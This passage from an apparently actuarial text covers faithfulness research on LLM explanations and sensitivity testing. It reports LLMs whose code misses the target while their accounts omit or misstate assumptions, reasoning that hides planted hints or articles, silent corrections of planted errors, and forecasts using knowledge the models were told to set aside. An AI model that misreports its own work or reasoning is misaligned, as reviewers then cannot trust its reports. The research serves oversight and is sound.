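3. The statement matches what the maker actually did.
4. The reader can act on it.

In the long-term care filings, actuaries knew what lapse rate they were assuming, wrote it down and used it. The regulators who read the filings could not tell that the rate was wrong, so the fourth premise did not hold.

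Standards can largely take the other three for granted when a person selects each assumption. An actuary who chose a tail factor of 1.05 knows about it and can report it. An LLM that writes both a model's code and the explanation of it might get one right and the other wrong. It might also use a method correctly without stating what the method assumes.

Zhang and Coston tested this in a study published in November 2026. They asked 11 LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for a predictive model and explain it, in three settings where the obvious approach predicts the wrong thing.

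### When past decisions change the outcomes

Child welfare staff want to know the risk to a child if they do nothing. But a model trained on all past reports to predict which children will be reported again relies on records that include families staff had already helped.

The two quantities are easy to compare. Let p be the share of children with recorded features X whose cases staff investigated, Y(1) the outcome with an investigation and Y(0) the outcome without one. If staff had no other information about the children's risk, then

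E[Y | X] = p × E[Y(1) | X] + (1 − p) × E[Y(0) | X]

The left side is what a model learns from all the records. The target is E[Y(0) | X], the last term without its weight.

Suppose one group of children has a 40 percent chance of a second report without help and a 10 percent chance with it, and staff investigate 90 percent of these cases. The recorded rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40, or 13 percent. A second group has a 20 percent chance without help and a 10 percent chance with it, but staff investigate only 10 percent of cases, so its recorded rate is 19 percent. A model trained on all the records would rank the second group as riskier, although the first group's risk without help is twice as high.

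Zhang and Coston accepted three ways of correcting this. The code could train the model only on children whose cases staff did not investigate. It could train on all children with the decision as an input, then set that input to "not investigated" when making predictions. Or it could train on only the uninvestigated cases and weight each by 1 / (1 − p), where p is the probability of investigation, so that a child of a kind that staff did not investigate one time in ten would count ten times. All three still require the two conditions from the earlier child welfare example, that staff did not act on signs of risk missing from the records and that they left some children of every kind uninvestigated.

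### How often the code was right

In the healthcare setting, the task was to estimate patients' expected costs if they did not join a program of extra care, using a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues. In the employment setting, the task was to estimate people's expected earnings without job training. Each LLM received a description of the task, an explanation of each column and ten sample rows.

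Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of the prompt. One gave no further guidance. Three explained in plain language how staff would use the predictions and how past decisions might have affected the outcomes, with increasing detail about the target. The other three gave the target and its main assumption in formal notation, told the LLM which records to train on, or did both. They sent each version to every LLM 30 times for each of four datasets, two of them from child welfare, and collected 9,240 responses.

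The table shows how often the code aimed at the right target. The first figure in each cell is for six older LLMs tested in August 2026, and the second is for five newer ones tested in September.

| Guidance in the prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 23% | 0% / 2% | 20% / 78% |
| Plain description of the decision, target left implicit | 51% / 100% | 57% / 99% | 51% / 99% |
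| Formal target and assumption | 93% / 100% | 96% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| Which records to train on | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Target, assumption and records | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% |

To write suitable code, the newer LLMs needed only a few sentences of ordinary English about how the agency works. The older ones, given the same description, wrote suitable code about half the time. Without the description, the newer LLMs differed greatly. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of 30 responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

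The LLMs arguably did what the user requested, since the child welfare prompt literally asked for a model of who would be reported again. But the prompt also said the model would inform future decisions about which cases to investigate, and it mentioned the services that investigated families received. A careful analyst would at least have asked about the difference between the request and its purpose. The study had no human comparison, so it is unknown how many human analysts would have noticed that difference.

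Zhang and Coston judged the code without running it, so their results also do not measure how wrong the predictions would have been. The formula suggests that the error would vary a lot. In the child welfare data, staff investigated about half of all cases, but in the healthcare data, fewer than 1 percent of patients joined the program, so for most patients E[Y | X] would be close to the target. The 2 percent success rate in healthcare may therefore matter less than it appears, except for the kinds of patients who often joined.

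The employment data come from a famous job training study that researchers have used for decades to teach this problem. Zhang and Coston suspect that the LLMs did better on these data because the literature on the study was in their training data. If so, the 78 percent may overstate how well they would do on an insurer's private data.

### What the explanations left out

The newer LLMs often acknowledged the problem in their explanations but did not correct for it in their code. Without guidance, this happened in 57 percent of child welfare responses, 40 percent of healthcare responses and 14 percent of employment responses. GPT-6 Astra acknowledged the problem in 28 of its 30 child welfare responses and corrected for it in none.

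In child welfare, 63 of the 86 responses with such explanations warned that the model did not estimate risk without intervention. ASOP No. 56 requires actuaries to report known weaknesses of this kind, and a user who read the warning could have asked for a different model. In healthcare, only 25 of 60 responses included such a warning. The other 35 mentioned the issue without making clear that it applied to the model.

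When the prompt gave only the procedure, telling the LLM to train on cases without intervention, nearly all the code was suitable. But in only 2.4 percent of those responses from the older LLMs, and 21.1 percent from the newer ones, did the LLM name at least one of the assumptions that make the procedure valid. Zhang and Coston counted a response as naming an assumption even if it left out others and did not discuss whether the assumption was plausible.

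Other results in the study suggest that the newer LLMs could state these assumptions but tended to omit them when the user had chosen the method. When the prompt described the decision in plain language and left the LLMs to choose a procedure, they named an assumption in 133 of the 139 child welfare responses that Zhang and Coston could score. When the prompt specified the procedure, they named one in 54 of 150, and Opus 5.5 wrote 29 of those. The share also fell in healthcare, from 63 to 11 percent, and in employment, from 58 to 16 percent.

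An actuary in that position is in much the same situation as one whose finance director insists on a tail factor of 1.05. Under ASOP No. 41, the actuary must consider whether the choice is reasonable for the purpose, and say so if it significantly conflicts with their own judgment or if they cannot judge it. Most of the LLMs simply carried out the instruction. Users who dictate a method may have the greatest need to be told what it assumes, since they may have picked it up from a colleague or an earlier project without learning when it applies.

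The study's results on whether explanations match the code are more encouraging. Zhang and Coston called a response misleading if it claimed without qualification that the model estimated the intended target, but the code did not do so or the explanation misdescribed the code. With the three plain-language prompts, 8.1 percent of the older LLMs' responses were misleading, compared with 3.8 percent without guidance. These LLMs may have repeated a prompt's description of the right target even when their code did not estimate it. For example, one LLM trained a model on all the child welfare cases and then told the user that the model ranked children by their risk if nobody investigated. With the same prompts, 0.15 percent of the newer LLMs' responses were misleading (2 of 1,350).

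These scores came from another LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers checked against their own judgment. It was very reliable at judging whether the code had the right target, agreeing with them on 104 of 105 responses from newer LLMs. It was less useful for judging explanations, because it marked all 105 as accurate when the human scorer had found errors in 3. The true rate of inaccurate explanations among newer LLMs is probably low, but higher than the scores suggest. Even an accurate explanation of what the code does may not reveal why the LLM chose that approach.

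### Asking the system directly

A reviewer who notices a missing assumption can ask about it. In a follow-up, Zhang and Coston asked the older LLMs which child welfare cases they had used for training and how confident they were that this choice avoided distortion from the services some families received. The LLMs could answer "N/A" if their approach did not try to avoid this distortion. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, they answered "N/A" for 306 of the 410 responses with unsuitable code, which would have alerted the reviewer, but also for 104 of the 830 responses with suitable code.

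The answers depended partly on the form of the question. In 331 of 1,260 cases, an LLM chose "N/A" when asked for a percentage but gave a confidence level, such as "somewhat confident," when offered a list of categories. The wording of the two questions also differed slightly, so the answer format may not be the only cause. A reviewer could still have received two different accounts of the same code. The question also pointed directly to the problem, so a reviewer would have to think of the problem before asking about it.

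Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts state the target and its assumptions in the prompt, then check which outcome the code predicts, which records it uses and how it weights them. Nobody has yet tested whether this advice works. It also covers only the fault that the study examined. In the healthcare setting, code that corrected for past decisions still used cost as a stand-in for need. An analyst who followed the advice would have to know enough to question that choice too. An actuary who signs the resulting report takes responsibility for the choice unless the report discloses otherwise.

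## Whether an AI system's explanation shows what drove its estimate

Zhang and Coston could check whether LLMs had described their models accurately by comparing each description with the code. A reviewer has no such check when an LLM states a probability directly or picks one tail factor over another. The probability or choice comes from calculations across billions of learned weights, and often the only explanation of it in words is the one the LLM writes.

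An AI system's explanation of its estimate can be plausible without being faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation seems or how closely it resembles human reasoning, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the decision. Suppose an AI analyst sets the tail factor at 1.10 and gives rising medical costs as the reason. An actuary may well agree. But if the AI analyst copied 1.10 from last year's report without saying so, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also report a bad reason.

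Financial supervisors want explanations to support accountability and consumer trust. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as how far someone can explain a model's output to a human. This definition doesn't cover how to check whether the explanation is true.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers cannot look up an LLM's true reasons and compare them with the stated ones. For the same reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that its comparison of faithfulness measures cannot determine which one is closest to the truth. Researchers instead test for things that should follow if an explanation is faithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, name four:

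- Each stated step affects the answer.
- The answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on some other cause.
- The explanation includes every important factor.
- The reasoning is sound.

The last is debatable, since an accurate report of bad reasoning would fail it.

The basic experiment is to change one piece of evidence, run the system again and see whether the answer and the explanation move together.

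| | Explanation changes | Explanation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Consistent with a faithful explanation | The evidence mattered, but the explanation does not show it |
| Answer stays the same | The explanation cites evidence that may not have mattered | The evidence probably had little effect |

Two things make such a test harder to interpret. First, LLMs often answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers have to repeat each version to separate the effect of the evidence from chance. Second, an LLM may have several ways to reach an answer. If it can either recall that the square root of 144 is 12 or work it out, deleting the working won't change its answer, even if it would normally have used that working.

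### Feature attribution in fitted models

Analysts usually explain a prediction from a fitted model, such as one that prices car insurance, by dividing it among the model's inputs, or features. Most use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to share a joint profit fairly among partners. SHAP is a widely used tool for estimating these values.

Suppose a model predicts annual claims from a driver's age and car. The average prediction over all customers is $500, and the prediction for one young driver with a powerful car is $900. To attribute the $400 difference to age and car, the analyst also needs the model's average prediction when only one of them is known.

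| Known features | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | $500 |
| Age only | $600 |
| Car only | $650 |
| Age and car | $900 |

Age adds $100 if it comes first and $250 if it comes after the car. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

Age = ½ × (600 − 500) + ½ × (900 − 650) = $175

Car = ½ × (650 − 500) + ½ × (900 − 600) = $225

The two values add up to the $400 difference, which is one of the method's attractions. But they don't show that youth and a powerful car together add more than the total of what each adds alone. A second model in which age always adds $175 and the car always adds $225 would produce the same explanation. Without information about the car, the prediction would fall by $300 in the first model and by $225 in the second.

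The values also depend on the analyst's choices, such as the comparison group. If the analyst compares the driver with other young drivers instead of all customers, the contribution of age shrinks toward zero, although the premium is the same. The analyst also chooses how to fill in an unknown feature, such as the car. Averaging over all cars gives a different answer from averaging over the cars that young people drive. The second method can give age credit even in a model that does not use age, because age helps predict the car.

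In *Why AI interpretations might be lying to you*, an article for Australian actuaries, Huang imagines a customer whose premium has risen by 30 percent. The insurer replies that, according to SHAP, the customer's age added $20 relative to the average for a chosen reference population. Even if the figure is correct, the customer would not know from it why age matters or how to reduce their risk. Feature attribution describes how a model uses its inputs, but it does not establish what causes claims or whether the model is predicting the right quantity. For the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, an accurate attribution would have explained the predicted cost without correcting the mistake of treating cost as need.

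A dishonest modeler can also manipulate some of these tools. A partial dependence plot shows how predictions vary with one feature. To draw one for age, the analyst sets every customer's age to 20, averages the predictions, and repeats this for each other age. The calculation includes customers who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. Huang describes research with Xin and Hooker in which they altered a model's predictions mainly for combinations of features that few or no real customers have. The original plot rose from about 0.140 to 0.160 with age. The altered one was nearly flat at about 0.142, although predictions for real customers had hardly changed. Huang advises actuaries to look at individual predictions and real groups of customers, and to compare several interpretation methods.

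### Written reasoning in LLMs

Many LLMs write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. The steps often improve the answer, but they may not show how the LLM reached it, because an LLM computes many things in parallel and text can only give one step after another. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by internally combining a rough estimate of the sum with more exact calculation. When asked for its method, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

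In a common test, researchers plant a hint, such as a suggested answer, in the prompt and check whether the LLM's explanation acknowledges its influence. When a hint had swayed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Those LLMs date from early 2025, and newer ones are harder to sway with such hints, so the test is less informative about them. The hints are also artificial, and a reviewer of forecasts would want to know whether explanations acknowledge the influence of ordinary evidence, such as news articles.

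### A forecasting LLM with evidence removed and added

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) reports such a test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B. This LLM has about 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and its developers trained it specifically to forecast. The model receives a question, such as where a rapper's first court hearing will take place, usually with summaries of up to five news articles. It then writes its reasoning, an answer and the probability that the answer is correct.

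For 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time and averaged the stated probability over three runs. The probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those cases (23 percent), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs with all the articles present. Across all the cases, the correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning was only 0.22.

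The 23 percent is a rough figure. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by the overlap of words and characters, so they could miss a small edit that reversed the argument. They also ran each prompt only three times, so some of the five-point shifts may have been chance rather than the effect of something the reasoning left out.

The researchers then inserted one misleading article, written by another LLM, into the prompts for 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81.2 percent of the questions. It mentioned the article but resisted it in 14.7 percent, and adopted the evidence without mentioning the article in 2.5 percent (12 questions). Those 12 make up 2.9 percent of the questions on which the article swayed the forecast. A question counted as disclosed if any of three runs mentioned the article. The share of individual runs with undisclosed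 influence was slightly higher, at 3.8 percent.

The 2.9 and 23 percent figures are not comparable, because one counts citations and the other measures changes in wording, and they cover different sets of cases. The insertion test is still encouraging about disclosure, because a reviewer who read the reasoning would usually have found the false article. But the forecaster's judgment was poor, since it treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence.

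### Reading the internal activity

Sarfati and colleagues also looked for the missing information in the forecaster's activations, the numbers an LLM computes while processing text. They trained a probe, a small statistical model, to predict from these activations whether the forecaster's answer would be correct. They then checked whether the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecaster's stated probability when the evidence changed.

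It did in 83.6 percent of the 1,792 removal and insertion cases, and in 78.5 percent of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed. The researchers call the probe a "lie detector," which overstates what it can do. It can show that the forecaster's confidence has shifted, but it cannot identify which article caused the shift or establish an intent to conceal it. A reviewer also needs access to the activations, which customers of commercial LLMs generally do not have.

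To test whether the reasoning decides the forecast at all, the researchers also made a version of the LLM with about 32 billion weights answer immediately, with its reasoning left blank. On the main test set, the immediate answer matched the LLM's most common answer after reasoning for 67 percent of questions. The stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the LLM corrected it after reasoning 4 percent of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time.

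The researchers conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. On two other sets of questions, however, the match fell to 64 and 56 percent. A match also does not prove that the reasoning had no effect, since a person who guesses a sum correctly may still work it out before writing it down. But the small gain in accuracy suggests that the written steps were seldom the main basis for the forecasts.

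The study comes from Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting AI systems, and Eternis, which built the forecaster. Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that activations reveal more than text does, and its AI platform ran the experiments with human feedback. No independent group has repeated the experiments yet.

### Larger LLMs and harder questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran related tests on two much larger LLMs, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Several of the researchers work at Goodfire, so this is not independent confirmation. The team trained probes to predict each LLM's final answer from its activations partway through the reasoning. They also gave another LLM the reasoning so far and asked which answer that reasoning pointed to.

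On broad knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the final answer almost from the start, well before the text indicated one. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged more gradually. The researchers scored the difference between how fast the answer emerged in the activations and in the text, with zero meaning the same speed. For DeepSeek-R1, the score was 0.417 on the knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

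Written reasoning therefore seems more informative when the LLM needs it to solve the problem. A reserve calculation with many steps may resemble the science questions, while choosing a familiar tail factor may be closer to recall. Probes could predict answers to the same knowledge questions earlier in the reasoning of the largest version of DeepSeek-R1 than in that of smaller versions. If that pattern continues, better LLMs will write less informative reasoning for routine work.

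In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to forecast events using only knowledge from before January 2023. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before the earliest training cutoff among the LLMs, and those of another 276 became known only after the latest cutoff. If the LLMs had followed the instruction, they should have done about equally well on both sets.

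The three LLMs trained to reason at length produced text with no sign of later knowledge 98.8 percent of the time. Their forecasts were still clearly better on events from their training period than on events outside it. The gap was 0.097 on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. The other six LLMs had a smaller gap of 0.067.

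The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two LLMs on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On events that neither could have known about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. The reasoning therefore omitted a major influence on the estimates, and a reviewer reading it would have found almost nothing wrong.

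### Planting an error in the reasoning

Another approach leaves the question alone and changes the reasoning. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, built a benchmark of 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each problem they inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the LLM's own reasoning and let it continue. They counted the result as faithful if it met two conditions:

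1. The reasoning and the answer agreed, both with and without the planted argument, or the LLM explained why it changed position.
2. The planted argument changed the position taken in the LLM's later reasoning or in its answer.

Across 12 open-weight LLMs, 49.7 percent of the results were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73 percent of cases and GPT-OSS 120B in 28 percent. The average by area ranged from 24 percent in code to 70 percent in law. Accuracy predicted faithfulness poorly once the researchers accounted for differences between LLMs and areas.

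Most failures appeared only after the researchers planted an error, often because the LLM returned to a better answer without mentioning the mistake, so the result does not mean that half of ordinary explanations are false. Under the second condition, an LLM that openly rejected the error and kept its original answer would also fail, which seems too strict. Silent corrections are still a problem for a reviewer, because the written argument supports one answer while the report gives another.

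Training may explain part of the variation. In two families of LLMs, reinforcement learning that rewarded mainly correct answers lowered faithfulness, from 60 to 46 percent in one and from 61 to 51 percent in the other, Olmo 3. A different measure suggested that Olmo 3's faithfulness may increase over the later stages of training, so the two measures seem to capture different things.

### Explanations as a guide to behavior

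That second measure comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the LLM will do in similar cases. They tested 18 LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks such as judging from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease. Another LLM saw the answer and predicted how the first would judge a patient who differed in one or two details. It made the prediction once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removed:

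Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the gain is 9/30, or 30 percent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent, depending on the LLM.

The researchers tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped, whatever its source, by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated LLM that had given the same answer. The gain for the GPT-5 family fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and the gains for the other four families fell by less. LLMs therefore appear to have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks, which counts against the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues that LLMs have no access to the processes behind their answers. But the advantage is small, since around nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanations came from an LLM that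 could see only the question and the answer.

About 6 to 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting LLMs got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

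Barez and colleagues draw a more skeptical conclusion from the earlier evidence. They classified 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7 percent relied on it as a true account of an LLM's computation. They want researchers to verify such accounts before relying on them, but to keep using them for communication and monitoring. This is compatible with the positive case, and Noah Siegel is an author of both papers. The stricter view, that explanations deserve no weight at all as evidence, appears in the framework for actuarial sign-off in *Who Signs the Opinion?*

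The strict view has practical support because a reader cannot tell a misleading explanation from an accurate one by reading it, and an average gain gives little assurance to an actuary who signs a single reserve. Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. Still, explanations improved predictions, and an LLM's own explanation improved them more than an outsider's did, which suggests that explanations have some value as evidence.

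### What a reviewer can infer

An explanation that names a factor gives the reviewer a reason to test that factor. The harder question is what to infer when it does not mention one. Let p be the chance, before reading the explanation, that the factor affected the estimate, and s the share of real influences that the explanation leaves out. If the LLM never names a factor that had no effect, then

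P(influence | no mention) = p × s / (p × s + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 50 percent. If the explanation doesn't mention the factor, the chance that it influenced the estimate falls to about 4 percent with the 3.8 percent omission rate for planted articles, but only to 43 percent with the 75 percent omission rate for hints to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reviewer rarely knows which rate applies to the system and the kind of evidence at hand, so a factor's omission from the explanation is weak grounds for ruling it out.

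*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) reports that asking an LLM to reconsider its explanation does not make the explanation more faithful. It proposes testing specific claims in the explanation by running the system on edited inputs. If the AI analyst attributes its tail factor of 1.10 to rising medical costs, the reviewer can remove the cost data and run the analysis several times, then do the same with last year's report, which the explanation did not mention. If the factor drops to 1.05 only when the report is missing, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

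Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. An actuary could check the cost data and decide that 1.10 is reasonable, whatever led the AI analyst to choose it. That check may be enough to support this year's reserve, but it gives little reason to trust next year's, because an AI analyst that copied the figure from an old report may copy it again after medical costs have stopped rising.

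## Sensitivity testing: changing an assumption to see what moves

A sensitivity test changes an input or assumption to see how far the result moves. A reviewer can run one by removing last year's report from an AI analyst's inputs and repeating the analysis. Actuaries have long tested their own models this way. In ASOP No. 56, the Actuarial Standards Board lists sensitivity testing among the ways to check a model. The actuary varies key assumptions and confirms that the output changes as expected. If the reserve fell when the tail factor rose, for example, a formula would probably be wrong. The standard also requires actuaries who report a model's results to understand its "major sensitivities."

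Three other kinds of test are easy to confuse with this one.

| Test | What the analyst does | Example for the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity test | Changes an assumption and measures how far the result moves | Raise the tail factor from 1.05 to 1.10 |
| Scenario test | Changes several assumptions together to describe one possible future | Medical costs surge, raising both the tail factor and the expected loss ratio |
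| Stress test | Sets assumptions to severe values to see whether the company could cope | At a loss ratio of 100 percent and a tail factor of 1.10, could the insurer pay 39.4 million? |
| Uncertainty analysis | Varies all the uncertain assumptions to find the spread of results | Draw thousands of tail factors and loss ratios at random and plot the reserves |

A scenario test does not show which of the changed assumptions moved the result, as Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) note in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*. An uncertainty analysis shows how uncertain an estimate is but not which assumptions are responsible. Researchers often use the terms "uncertainty analysis" and "sensitivity analysis" interchangeably. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity analysis, and 24 contained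 only an uncertainty analysis.

### One assumption at a time

The most common method is to change one assumption, record the result, put the assumption back and move on to the next. In the Bornhuetter-Ferguson example, the base case has a tail factor of 1.05 and an expected loss ratio of 70 percent, which gives a reserve of 25.56 million. The changes from that base, in millions, are:

Tail factor raised to 1.10: 27.58 − 25.56 = 2.02

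Loss ratio raised to 75 percent: 27.38 − 25.56 = 1.83 (before rounding)

Both raised: 29.55 − 25.56 = 3.99

The two separate changes add up to 3.85 million, so 0.14 million appears only when both assumptions change. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it arises because the formula multiplies expected claims by the unpaid share, so a higher tail factor applies to a larger amount of claims. The interaction is small here, so an actuary who ran only the two single tests would have a good idea of what the reserve depends on.

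The method can fail completely for other formulas. Suppose an insurer's gain or loss from interest rates is y = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is an unexpected change in rates and x₂ is the mismatch between how its investments and its debts respond to rates. In the base case, both x₁ and x₂ are zero.

Change only x₁ to 1: y = 1 × 0 = 0

Change only x₂ to 1: y = 0 × 1 = 0

Change both to 1: y = 1 × 1 = 1

Someone who tested one assumption at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the whole result.

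The more assumptions a model has, the more combinations are missed by changing one assumption at a time. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible values of three assumptions as a cube with the base case at its center. Changing one assumption at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within a sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten assumptions, the equivalent share is only 0.25 percent. These figures are shares of the possible combinations and don't measure how much risk the method misses. If a model adds up the effects of its assumptions, the effect of changing several together is the sum of their separate effects, and Saltelli and colleagues accept that the method is adequate for linear models. But only 7 percent of the models in their review were clearly linear, while 42 percent of the sensitivity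 analyses changed one assumption at a time.

Changing one assumption at a time is also common in finance. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers that value the flexibility to delay, expand or abandon an investment, all of which mentioned sensitivity analysis. Two thirds changed one assumption at a time, and only four used a method that varied all of the chosen assumptions together across their ranges. One reason is convenience, since if only one assumption has changed, it must have caused any change in the result. A less defensible reason is that varying everything can produce a range too wide for the client to find the estimate useful.

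### Sobol indices

Variance-based methods vary all the assumptions together and then divide the variance of the results among them. The usual measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. The first-order index measures the effect of an assumption Xᵢ on its own:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

It is the share of the variance in the result Y that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of Xᵢ. The total index also includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ:

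Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here X₋ᵢ means all the assumptions except Xᵢ, so the total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew the values of all the other assumptions.

In the interest rate example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each averages zero. Learning x₁ doesn't change the expected result, which is x₁ × 0 = 0, so its first-order index is 0. Learning only x₂ still leaves all of the variance, on average, so the total index for x₁ is 1. The same holds for x₂. An assumption with these two values matters only in combination with others. The two total indices add up to 2 because each counts the same interaction.

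Suppose the reserve's tail factor is equally likely to be 1.05 or 1.10, its loss ratio is equally likely to be 70 or 75 percent, and the two are independent. The first-order indices are then 0.548 for the tail factor and 0.451 for the loss ratio, with less than 0.001 left for the interaction. An actuary with time to research only one assumption should therefore choose the tail factor.

The indices depend on the ranges and probabilities that the analyst assigns. A wider range for the loss ratio would have ranked it first. The standard version also treats the assumptions as independent, although a rise in medical costs could push up both the tail factor and the loss ratio. The number of runs can be another obstacle. According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), the usual design takes N(p + 2) runs for p assumptions, where N is the size of the random sample.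 Ten assumptions and a sample of 1,000 therefore require 12,000 runs, which a reserving spreadsheet can handle easily but a slow simulation may not.

### Testing an epidemic model

CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London, helped persuade the UK government in March 2020 to try to suppress COVID-19. It simulates individuals in households, schools, universities and workplaces, and has 940 input parameters. Researchers in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published a sensitivity study of it in 2021. With advice from the model's developers, they explored 60 of the parameters and chose 19 for the main test. They gave each one a range of plausible values and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios.

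In the stricter scenario, Imperial's original report projected 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The average across the new runs was almost twice as high, and a few unlikely combinations of inputs gave totals five to six times as high. The spread of the results, relative to their average, was about three times the spread of the inputs in the stricter scenario and about twice the spread of the inputs in the looser one.

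Three parameters accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one: the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. Interactions between parameters accounted for roughly 10 to 20 percent of the variance, and testing one parameter at a time would have missed them. A minister who saw only the single projection of 8,700 deaths could not have known how much it depended on a guess about how well people would keep their distance.

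Even with this wider range, recorded UK deaths were well above most results in the stricter scenario. The looser scenario fitted better, but still poorly. In both, the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Imperial's researchers had never claimed that their inputs would reproduce the death counts of the following months. But the study shows that a careful test of 19 parameters can still leave out the main source of error, which may be the choice of scenario or a process missing from the model.

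### Sensitivity auditing

Some of what a sensitivity test misses was settled before anyone built the model. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) proposed "sensitivity auditing" for models that inform public policy. An audit covers the whole modeling process, including who framed the question and why, and it involves people outside the modeling team. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, explain its seven rules, which in paraphrase are:

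1. Check whether the mathematics serves to inform people or to impress them.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those the modelers have forgotten.
3. Check whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty of the inputs.
4. Find the assumptions that matter most before critics do.
5. Make the model open to inspection.
6. Ask whether the model answers the right question and whose concerns it leaves out.
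7. Carry out thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses.

A Dutch case shows what applying the second rule can uncover. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukemia and living near overhead power lines. The government asked the national public health institute how many cases the power lines would account for if the link were causal. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with a national total of about 110. De Jong and colleagues later searched the calculation for assumptions and found 35, some of which the institute had not stated in its report. A workshop that included the institute's own experts then ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the result.

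The first assumption on the list was that power lines cause leukemia at all. An ordinary sensitivity test would probably not have varied it, because it was part of the government's question. The most influential assumptions also tended to have the weakest support. Workshop participants considered the most problematic ones to be those hidden in numbers that the institute had taken from other disciplines, such as relative risks from studies of patients.

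The third rule applies to the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which ranks countries by the test results of 15-year-olds. Lo Piano and colleagues point out that the standard error the organizers report for each country's score reflects chance in the selection of students, but not decisions to exclude recent immigrants or students with special needs. In some countries, these exclusions removed more than 5 percent of potential participants.

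An audit depends heavily on who takes part. It produces a list of assumptions and a debate about them instead of a number, and nobody can show that the list is complete. It would also be excessive for a routine reserve. But in the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, someone following the sixth rule would have asked whether predicted cost was the right thing to measure, a question that no test of the algorithm's inputs would have raised.

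### What a tester can change in an AI forecaster

When an LLM gives a 30 percent chance that unpaid claims will exceed 28 million, a tester cannot simply change its assumption about medical costs, because that assumption is not a separate input like the tail factor in a reserving spreadsheet.

Sobol indices do not solve this problem because the calculation needs inputs with a probability distribution, and it is not clear what distribution a tester should assign to all the ways of asking a question. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Xiao, 2025) adapts the indices to neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs, but those inputs still need a distribution.

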